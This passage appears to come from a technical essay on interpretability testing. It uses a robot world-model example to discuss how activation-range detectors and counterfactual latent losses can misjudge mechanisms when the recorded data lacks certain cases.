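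The third value is 0 in every recorded scene, so it belongs to a hidden pathway under the definition used for language models. Researchers explaining ordinary behavior have good reason to exclude such pathways from a test, but the network needs this one to predict the fall. Liu and Chen's detector limits later neurons to the ranges seen in natural runs. If those ranges came from the recorded scenes, the detector could flag the network's correct prediction as the product of a wrong mechanism.

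The counterfactual latent loss has the same problem. It needs natural examples of a leaning block without a hand, and the records have none. A tester who drops every swap that lacks such examples will have more natural tests, but will lose the combinations meant to take the tests beyond the data. Grant and colleagues had a mild form of this problem in their language-model experiment, where the dataset contained few suitable examples, so they generated new inputs. The robot's designer could do the same by giving the world model a leaning block and a no-op. That run would show the network's actual internal state under inaction, and the designer could use it as a base or source for further swaps.
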